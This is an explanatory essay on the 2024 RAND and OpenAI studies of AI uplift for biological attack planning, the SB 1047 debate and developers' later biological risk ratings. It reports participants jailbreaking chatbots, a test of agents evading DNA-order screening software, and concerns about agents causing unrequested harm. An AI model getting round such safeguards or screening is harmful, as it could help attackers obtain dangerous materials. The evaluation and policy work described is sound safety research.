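# How AI safety advocates answered the 2024 studies that found no bioweapons uplift

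## The 2024 studies and the bill they were used against

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, each published an experiment on whether AI chatbots help people plan or prepare a biological attack. Neither team found a statistically significant effect. On February 7, a week after the second experiment appeared, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. One of its stated purposes was to keep such models from helping anyone create a weapon of mass destruction. Opponents of AI regulation cited the experiments as a sign that no evidence supported this fear, and advocates of AI safety rules answered that the experiments could not support that conclusion.

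The fear is that someone who wants to do harm but lacks training in biology could use a chatbot as a tutor. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, including scientific papers. According to the RAND study, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its biological attacks because its members did not understand the bacterium they were working with. A chatbot might have given them the knowledge they lacked.

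### How an uplift study works

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. A chatbot's answer can look alarming and still add nothing, because journals, textbooks and public health websites already contain a good deal of dangerous biology. Policy writers use *marginal risk* to mean the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it.

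To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups that attempt the same tasks. The control group can use only the internet, while the treatment group can use the internet and a model. Experts then score the answers, ideally without knowing which group they came from. The estimated uplift is the treatment group's average score minus the control group's.

Chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups, so researchers also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A *null result* is one with no statistically significant difference between the groups. A null result is more informative when the study has more *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.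 Small studies have little power, so they can detect large effects but usually miss modest ones.

### RAND's red teams

RAND announced its study on January 25, 2024, in a newsletter headed *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes a red-team exercise, in which experts play the attacker. Twelve teams of three people, called red cells, wrote plans for a biological attack. The suggested mix was a strategist, a person with relevant biology experience and a person who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

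The teams worked from four scenarios: a doomsday cult intent on global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group seeking to amplify its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional campaign. Three red cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one also had a model labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Both models were available in summer 2023 and were deliberately left unnamed. Nobody did laboratory work, so the exercise measured only planning.

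Accounts of the study give either 12 or 15 teams because the main comparison used 12 and the researchers added three more. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little background in biology or language models. A "black" cell was skilled at jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests so that a model answers questions it would normally refuse. All three worked on the third scenario with a model to help them. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the RAND and OpenAI studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts all 15.

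Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the red cells' plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless and fully achievable). They gave initial scores, debated them at a two-day meeting and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues do not describe this scoring as blind. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. This penalizes lopsided plans. A plan rated 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, lower than the 3.0 for a plan rated 3 on both.

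| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). With the two models pooled, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). No plan scored 7 or higher, the range labeled satisfactory on the experts' scale.

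Each score in the table comes from a single team, and the internet-only teams alone span 1.33 points, far more than any difference between the conditions' averages. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model, and the extra cells' results also suggest this. The crimson cells scored 2.12 and 1.25. The black cell scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, though only four experts rated its plan and it skipped the meeting that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the black cell's chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of the academic literature and gave the model little credit.

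The logs also help explain the null result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. The researchers estimate that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability, and that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to establish a difference of 0.22. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect in either direction.

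### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on January 31, 2024, describes a trial with more people and much shorter tasks. The 100 participants, who worked alone, were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and OpenAI noticed them spending a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

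Each participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of preparing an attack, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and the marking scheme. Its graders, working blind, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants to rate its difficulty.

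Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low for everyone, and GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

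Whether the result counts as null depends on a statistical choice. A team that tests many differences at once will find some that look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that tightens the threshold for significance as the number of comparisons grows. No difference passed the stricter threshold, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant had it tested total accuracy alone. Walsh reports that critics seized on this. Their point is fair but not decisive, because OpenAI had set out to look at five measures, and a researcher who picks out the one favorable measure after seeing the data will find effects that are not there. Still, the footnote shows that "no significant uplift" is a fragile summary of this trial, in which the people with GPT-4 did better on most of the accuracy and completeness scores.

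OpenAI's conclusion is therefore a little less reassuring than RAND's. OpenAI suggests that the unrestricted model, the larger sample, the different marking scheme and the switch from teams to individuals may explain the difference. It also acknowledges that its sample size allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes", that GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools, and that producing a good written answer falls far short of building a working weapon.

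Neither group offered its result as a forecast. Mouton and colleagues called it "an open question" whether their finding would last, and did not know whether attack planning was just beyond the models they tested or would always stay out of reach. OpenAI thought it possible that future systems "could provide sizable benefits to malicious actors". In 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by two other researchers, Brent and McKelvey.

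### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to the developers of *covered models*, defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the thresholds for operations, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

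The bill defined all of these duties in terms of *critical harm*. The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and whose conduct would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. A covered model, or a derivative of one, had to cause or "materially enable" the harm.

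One of the bill's exclusions bears directly on the January studies. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. This set a baseline of public information, much like the control group in an uplift study. A chatbot that repeated a public health website, even in an alarming transcript, would not have enabled a critical harm as the bill defined it.

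Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model, or versions others might derive from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the state's Attorney General access to the full one. The bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care and let them choose the tests.

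Before releasing a model, developers would also have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, put appropriate safeguards in place, and take reasonable steps to make the model's actions traceable to it, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to the bill (Kohler, 2024). If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, and the bill would have protected employee whistleblowers.

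The bill left enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages or ask a court for an order against the developer. Kohler notes that civil penalties were available only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to a person or property. Earlier drafts would also have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers.

The bill was introduced on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 21, according to Bustamante (2024), *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. In June, Assembly amendments removed the limited duty exemption, which had freed developers from most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability. On August 15, Wiener made further changes in response to industry advice, including removing the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved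 the amended version a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to Tech Policy Press' legislation tracker for the *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In a part of his veto message quoted in IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes*, he objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

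No publicly available model met the bill's definition of a covered model at the time. In its June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill therefore did not cover GPT-4 or the two unnamed models in RAND's study. Opponents could take this as an admission that the state was legislating against a danger nobody had seen, while the bill's defenders saw it as the reason tests of GPT-4 could not settle the matter.

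Safety advocates gave three replies to the null results. The first was that legislators should write rules for future models and for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), because those are the systems the rules will govern. The second was that a null result for a weak model does not show that the model is safe, let alone that stronger ones are. The third was that duties triggered by tests place little burden on developers if the danger never appears.

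## The skeptics' case for regulating only on present evidence

The strongest case against new rules has four parts, and it does not depend on claiming that AI could never help a terrorist. First, the warnings of 2023 were about chatbots, and chatbots added little when researchers tested them. Second, the right measure is marginal risk, which is small if the dangerous information is already public and the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work. Third, a rule is certain to impose burdens, so whoever proposes it must show the benefit. Fourth, a claim about future models is not evidence if no present test could count against it. No single opponent made the whole argument; its parts come from a think tank, a group of academics, a coalition of policy groups and an online essayist.

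### What the warnings of 2023 had claimed

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, which opens with the skeptics' plainest account of the 2023 warnings. Experts had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for regulation of models that could help create new biological agents. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, had told Congress that within a few years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack. Some experts wanted to ban open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

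ITIF countered this with the RAND study, the OpenAI trial and a January 2024 paper from the congressionally mandated National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). ITIF called the change in expert opinion an "about-face", saying that experts had found on closer study that chatbots neither gave attackers new capabilities nor significantly improved old ones. It argued that early proposals for regulation would have stifled innovation without dealing with the biological danger.

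ITIF had a point about the quality of the early evidence. In a much-cited 2023 experiment, Soice and colleagues had small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) that the experiment had no comparison group with only the internet. Some people who had shared the early warnings also took the new result seriously. One of them, who thought it important to publicize the negative finding, posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI discuss it.

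"About-face" is still too strong, because RAND had not withdrawn a finding. Its preliminary report of October 2023 found that AI could generate concerning text and left the operational impact to future research, according to the abstract preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The January study carried out that research. RAND's tone did change, since in October it had told newsletter readers that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI's help.

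ITIF's quotation from the commission has a more serious fault, because it leaves out the opening words "At this time" from the sentence in NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) about language models not significantly increasing the risk. The commission's staff wrote the paper, which carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. They also cited the RAND study as a source for that sentence, so ITIF's three sources are closer to two independent ones. And they urged developers to think about guardrails *before* language models became more sophisticated, so their paper gives little support for waiting.

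ITIF quoted the RAND study more carefully, keeping the words "current generation." Mouton and colleagues had limited their finding to existing models and said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. Walsh thought even RAND's own summary, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, may have overstated the result, which was about planning.

The tests are less damaging to Amodei's warning than ITIF's account suggests. He told Congress that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably", and that a straightforward extrapolation pointed to a substantial risk in two to three years. Weak results for the chatbots of 2023 are about what he would have predicted. In their reply about future models and agents, safety advocates accept that the tested chatbots added little, but deny that the warning or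 the bill was about those chatbots.

### Marginal risk and the laboratory

A month after the two studies appeared, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for judging whether a model adds to a danger. This framework was more useful to the skeptics than ITIF's history. The paper focuses on open-weight models, and some of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked for companies that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

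The framework has six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then establishes how much risk exists without the model and what defenses society already has. The analyst can look for evidence of marginal risk only after these three steps. The fifth step is to assess how easily new defenses could counter the added risk, and the sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

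Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse, on dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. The biosecurity paper they examined offered no evidence of marginal risk. They cited both January studies as finding no significant increase in access to information, and added that a lack of information might not be a major barrier to an attack.

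Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight models already posed considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, which had real victims. They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. A skeptic could therefore say that an actual danger could meet the marginal-risk standard, and that biological weapons had not met it. But people who used the framework in the policy fight tended to overlook its limits. The framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defenses did.

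*Propaganda or Science*, an online essay attacking the evidence behind proposals to restrict open-weight models, reduces the question to two principles. Under the "principle of substitution", a model matters only if it provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle", the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making the weapon. The essay compares this to atomic bombs, which governments can control by restricting refined uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

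Both principles had respectable evidence behind them. OpenAI reported that a quick internet search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for making biological threats, yet bioterrorism remained rare, so access to a laboratory or expertise in microbiology was more likely to be the bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. These killed an average of 0.25 people each.

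The blocker principle is easy to misapply, though. *Propaganda or Science* gives an example in which missing knowledge makes up 0.1 percent of the difficulty of building a weapon, so that a model can remove only that 0.1 percent. This adds the obstacles together, but an attacker has to get past all of them, so the chances multiply. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of getting the science right and then a 1 percent chance of managing the laboratory work. The chance of success is 0.5 percent, and a perfect tutor in the science would double it, however hard the laboratory work was. If the same person already had a 95 percent chance of finding the science online, the tutor would raise the chance of success only from 0.95 to 1 percent. Difficult laboratory work keeps the *absolute* risk low, but the marginal risk is low because attackers can already find and use the information without AI.

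Not everyone accepts that laboratory work is such a barrier. Brent and McKelvey dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and struggle to write down. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Growing a pathogen is a different problem, so the example is only limited evidence against treating bench skills as an insurmountable barrier.

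Safety advocates mostly accepted marginal risk as the standard, which SB 1047 already applied through its exclusion for public information. They disputed how the skeptics interpreted the results, especially the inference from "no significant difference" to "little or no added risk", arguing that a null result in a weak model does not show safety.

### Who has to show what

The burden-of-proof argument needs no view about biology. It can be written as an inequality. Let Δp be the amount by which AI raises the yearly probability of an attack, H the harm the attack would do, r the share of the added risk that a rule would remove, and C the rule's yearly cost. The rule is worth having only if

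r × Δp × H > C.

Skeptics held that regulation was certain to impose some costs, that the January studies gave no reason to think AI made a biological attack more likely, and that nobody had shown regulation would remove much of any added risk. They argued that people who want the state to restrict lawful activity should supply estimates of these quantities. Some opponents of regulation, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, added that there would be time to act once evidence appeared.

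The problem is that H can be very large. If an attack would kill a million people, and AI raised its yearly probability by one in 100,000, a rule that removed half of the added risk would save five lives a year on average. No trial with 100 volunteers could detect a change that small. Skeptics can answer that a large enough H would justify restricting almost anything, including search engines, and that the benefits of AI may also be enormous. *Propaganda or Science* notes that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and that faster cures for several cancers could outweigh a hundred such attacks. That is true, but the warnings were mostly about pandemics, so the comparison with the anthrax letters leaves out the main danger.

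In June 2024, opponents of the bill wrote to California's legislators. The International Center for Law & Economics published their letter, which its director of innovation policy signed alongside people from the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and other mostly free-market groups. The letter does not mention biology or either of the January studies. It first objects to the precautionary principle, the idea that people who want to do something new must first show that it is safe. The signatories saw this principle in the bill's limited duty exemption, which they said would make developers guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models.

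That was an exaggeration, because a developer who could not give the required assurance could still train the model, subject to the bill's ordinary duties. In any case, the summer's amendments removed both the exemption and the Frontier Model Division, whose fees the signatories had also opposed.

Two of their complaints still applied after the bill was amended. The first was that, because computing gets cheaper, the $100 million threshold might cover one company's model but not an equal one that a competitor trained six months later. This is a good objection, but it could also support a wider law, since if the first model was dangerous, the second would be too. The second complaint was that liability would gradually phase out open-weight models near the frontier, since developers cannot control what others do with published parameters. The final bill's duties still extended to models that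 others had altered.

Neither the letter nor ITIF's essay contains an estimate of what compliance would cost. The essay's main example of overreach is a ban on open-weight models, which SB 1047 did not contain. "Certain costs" therefore meant costs that were certain to exist but of unknown size. The reply that duties triggered by tests cost little if the danger never appears is meant to show that C is small. If it is, even a modest chance of benefit would satisfy the inequality.

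### Forecasts that no test can count against

If advocates answer every null result with "wait for the next model", no result can count against their position. *Propaganda or Science* makes a similar complaint about research funding. It accuses a major funder of AI safety work of paying for studies that would reach the same conclusion "no matter the state of the world". It also objects to conclusions published without their data. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and that the models' ability to help an attacker was probably small but growing fast. Outsiders could not see the results behind that judgment.

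Skeptics could fairly ask what result from OpenAI's trial would have reassured anyone. OpenAI described the trial as a step toward a "tripwire" that would signal danger, but conceded that nobody yet knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous. It provisionally treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, though the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI also warned that in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

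Probability theory supports the skeptics up to a point. If a positive result would have raised the probability that chatbots are dangerous, a null result must lower it. The size of the drop depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. If someone is initially 30 percent sure that chatbots give attackers substantial help, and a study has 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a null result should lower that person's estimate to about 8 percent. With only 20 percent power, it should lower the estimate to about 27 percent. Both figures apply only to the models tested. A null result is weaker evidence about later models, because the forecast is that models will become more capable.

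Anthropic's forecast was also easier to prove wrong than this objection implies, because the company expected the risks to become real in two to three years "rather than five or more". The objection works against warnings that give no date and no test. A forecast that gives both can be tested like any other empirical claim, and the reply about future models depends on such a forecast.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

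Peppin and colleagues gave the most careful later statement of the skeptical view in a review they circulated in December 2024 and presented at a conference in June 2025. They asked whether the evidence justified the attention governments and companies were giving biological risk. They examined chatbots as sources of information and specialized AI tools for designing biological molecules, and concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about either.

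Peppin and colleagues' main complaint was that researchers had studied only one step in a long process. An attacker must also obtain materials, make the agent, test it and release it, and they knew of no experiment linking a chatbot's help with information to success in those later stages. They recommended analysis of the whole process, more attention to models built for biology, and policies that did not mandate tests of doubtful validity. The last recommendation is a problem for anyone who wants test results to trigger legal duties, because a poor test would trigger them unreliably.

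The review by Peppin and colleagues is weaker support for inaction than its headline finding suggests. It rests on four chatbot studies, and those that named their models tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and other systems from early 2024 or before. Peppin and colleagues noted that OpenAI had since found that a newer system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. They drew no conclusions about future models and called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of harm. They also quoted NSCEB's sentence, including the qualifier "At this time", as echoing their finding, although that sentence drew on the same RAND study.

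By 2026 some skeptics had changed position, but those who still doubted the danger could cite a laboratory experiment. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks with either a mid-2025 chatbot or the internet alone. Only 5 to 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot gave no significant help. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial tested the laboratory bottleneck much more directly than the January studies did, but with so few successes in either group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

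The experts Transformer interviewed did not dismiss the risk, and most worried more about a trained virologist using AI than about a novice using it. Their skepticism was about where to spend effort. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed that basic gaps in biosecurity came first, and the article suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA as a good place to start. ITIF had also preferred stronger biosecurity policies that applied regardless of the technology an attacker used. But in February 2026, no American rule required anyone to screen those DNA orders.

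## The first reply: rules should be written for future models and agents

Safety advocates could accept almost everything RAND and OpenAI had measured and still support SB 1047, because they wanted the bill to cover models that nobody had built yet. Their argument has three premises. First, AI models gain abilities with each generation, including some that matter in biology. Second, a law takes years to draft, pass and apply, and then stays in force for many more. Third, legislators should judge a law by the models it will govern, not by the ones on the market when they vote. If all three are true, a test of a 2023 chatbot cannot settle whether California needed the bill.

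RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and the first yearly audits under SB 1047 would have come in 2026, about two and a half years later. Research also adds delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, one of whom remarked that the research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

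The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same case in its June 2024 analysis by quoting the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank argued that policymaking moves more slowly than AI, that a new model's abilities are hard to predict, and that models spread quickly once they exist. It said waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

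This reply shows that "GPT-4 gave no significant help" does not imply "California needs no law". To show that California did need one, advocates must also argue that later models will raise the marginal risk while the law is in force, and more capable models will not necessarily do so. A model might get much better at virology and still be of little use to someone who cannot keep a cell culture alive. Defenses may improve too, and a legislator who judges a law by future models should also judge it by future defenses. The reply also does not show that legislators had to act in 2024, since they could have waited for a clearer warning.

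Wiener applied this argument in the bill's definition of a covered model. The committee's analysts estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations that would bring a model under the bill. They judged it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The January studies were consistent with that view, so the bill's supporters had nothing to retract. But because the bill was written for future models, the case for it rested on forecasts.

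### The forecasts of August 2024

On August 7, 2024, computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they worried about "the next generation of AI". They called it a historic mistake to strip out the bill's basic measures, and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year", when more capable systems were out. They also saw a real possibility that catastrophic risks would emerge within years if companies took no precautions. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They offered no measurements, so readers had to rely on the standing of the four signatories, none of whom was a biologist.

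Kevin Esvelt, an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab, spoke in support of California's AI regulation bill after a demonstration for lawmakers on August 14, the day before a committee vote that could have killed it. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio, which now tests AI models for biological risks. According to Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing*, he said that current models were not good enough to help someone cause a pandemic, because they kept making errors that would send an attacker down the wrong path. He thought that at the current rate of progress, models might be able to help someone do so in two to five years.

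He called the risk small, "but small does not mean zero". He was particularly concerned about pandemic viruses, because an attacker would need to infect only a handful of people, whereas anthrax has to be spread over a whole city. Many in his field found this fear plausible, though not everyone shared it.

Esvelt's forecast is the most useful of the three because it includes dates, August 2026 to August 2029, and a mechanism. If errors in a chatbot's advice protect the public, that protection should weaken as the errors, which researchers can count, become rarer.

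Wiener himself relied on experts' impressions of how fast models were improving. On August 11 he replied to Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress who had criticized the bill for addressing hypothetical existential risks. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the best models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". He supported this with press reports. One expert who had tested a model intensively said such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Esvelt expected that advanced models would soon be able to create *novel* pathogens, against which he saw no defense.

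Both remarks describe a trend without measuring it. Wiener did not mention the RAND study or OpenAI's trial, so Lofgren would not have learned from him that anyone had tested the claim. He also combined two dangers that later turned out to need separate treatment: helping a novice make a known pathogen, and inventing a new one, which is considerably harder.

Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) made a more cautious version of the argument in *Nature* later that year. Their article, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of whether GPT-4o could help people with ordinary bench work, such as keeping cells alive, separating a sample in a centrifuge and putting foreign genes into an organism. They called for much more testing and urged governments to decide sooner which risks deserved the most attention and what an adequate test would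 look like. Agreeing with them did not require supporting SB 1047.

### From chatbots to agents

Bengio and colleagues added that the risks were growing because companies were building agents that could "take significant actions without human direction". This covers both the fear that an attacker might use an agent as a better assistant and the fear that an agent might do serious harm that nobody had asked for. The bill's definition of critical harm included both, but the uplift studies are relevant only to the first.

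A participant in those studies had to think of a question, judge the model's answer and decide what to ask next, and might not recognize a mistake. An agent can break a goal into steps, search the literature, run biological software, check the results and try again if one looks wrong. Its user needs to know less, because the agent does some of the asking and checking.

If so, a study of people chatting with a model could understate what the model can do with tools. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable similarly said that much of the ability that matters in biology comes from chaining tools into automated workflows, or from moving between several models, and that a test of one model by itself will miss it.

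Agents have since become good at some of the computer-based parts of the work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. In one test, the model, with its safeguards removed, had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. It scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent across the tasks, and in some cases beat the published performance. Another test measured whether an agent could get around the screening software that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8 percent without safeguards, and refused every request with the public version's safeguards in place.

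OpenAI also had a firm called Sequitur Research test how much laboratory work the model could run by itself in a simulation. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, work that would have taken several weeks. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further instructions. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be worrying.

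The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, which an amateur lacks. An agent does not supply cells, equipment or manual skill, and it cannot transport a finished pathogen. The argument from agents therefore removes one reason for discounting the warnings, the clumsiness of chatbots, but does not address most of the laboratory bottleneck. The screening test is a partial exception, because an agent that can get a suspicious DNA order past the supplier has helped with materials as well as knowledge.

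Evidence about real attackers is thinner still. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which takes the danger seriously, says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, buying the materials, running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent or releasing a pathogen. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's 2026 biosecurity strategy, and her colleagues there have been exploring whether AI agents lower the expertise an attacker needs. She told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

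### What developers decided between 2024 and 2026

The leading companies rate their own models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These ratings are the closest thing to a public record of whether the forecasts came true. They need careful reading, because a company may apply one when it has found a dangerous ability or when it can no longer rule one out.

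The first change came in September 2024, within weeks of the professors' letter. OpenAI rated o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, as a medium biological and chemical risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule out that it did.

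OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and a computer terminal. It treated the agent as High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice "to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent*, the system card (the safety document it publishes with a new model), that it lacked "definitive evidence" of such an ability and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same rationale for the reasoning version of GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, a year after the professors' letter.

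Within the year the professors had given, both companies put stronger biological safeguards on their best models. The developers' tests could no longer rule out the danger, as many people had thought they could for GPT-4. This supports a modest reading of the prediction, but not the stronger reading that the danger itself would be plain. A precautionary rating reflects the limits of what a company knows, and a skeptic could reasonably point out that OpenAI had said so.

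The wording became firmer in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model sold under two names with different safeguards, is dated September 1 and uses two biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2, the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing *novel* weapons.

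OpenAI's language changed in the same way. In July 2026 it was still "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High. By November it had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol "meet" the High threshold, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The period Esvelt had forecast began in August 2026. If Anthropic is right about CB-1, he was close to correct at the earliest date he gave, though a known weapon is not necessarily a pandemic virus. Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast to Congress would also have come true roughly on time, but his own company issued the rating that supports it, so an outsider who distrusted his warning in 2023 has little reason to treat the rating as independent confirmation.

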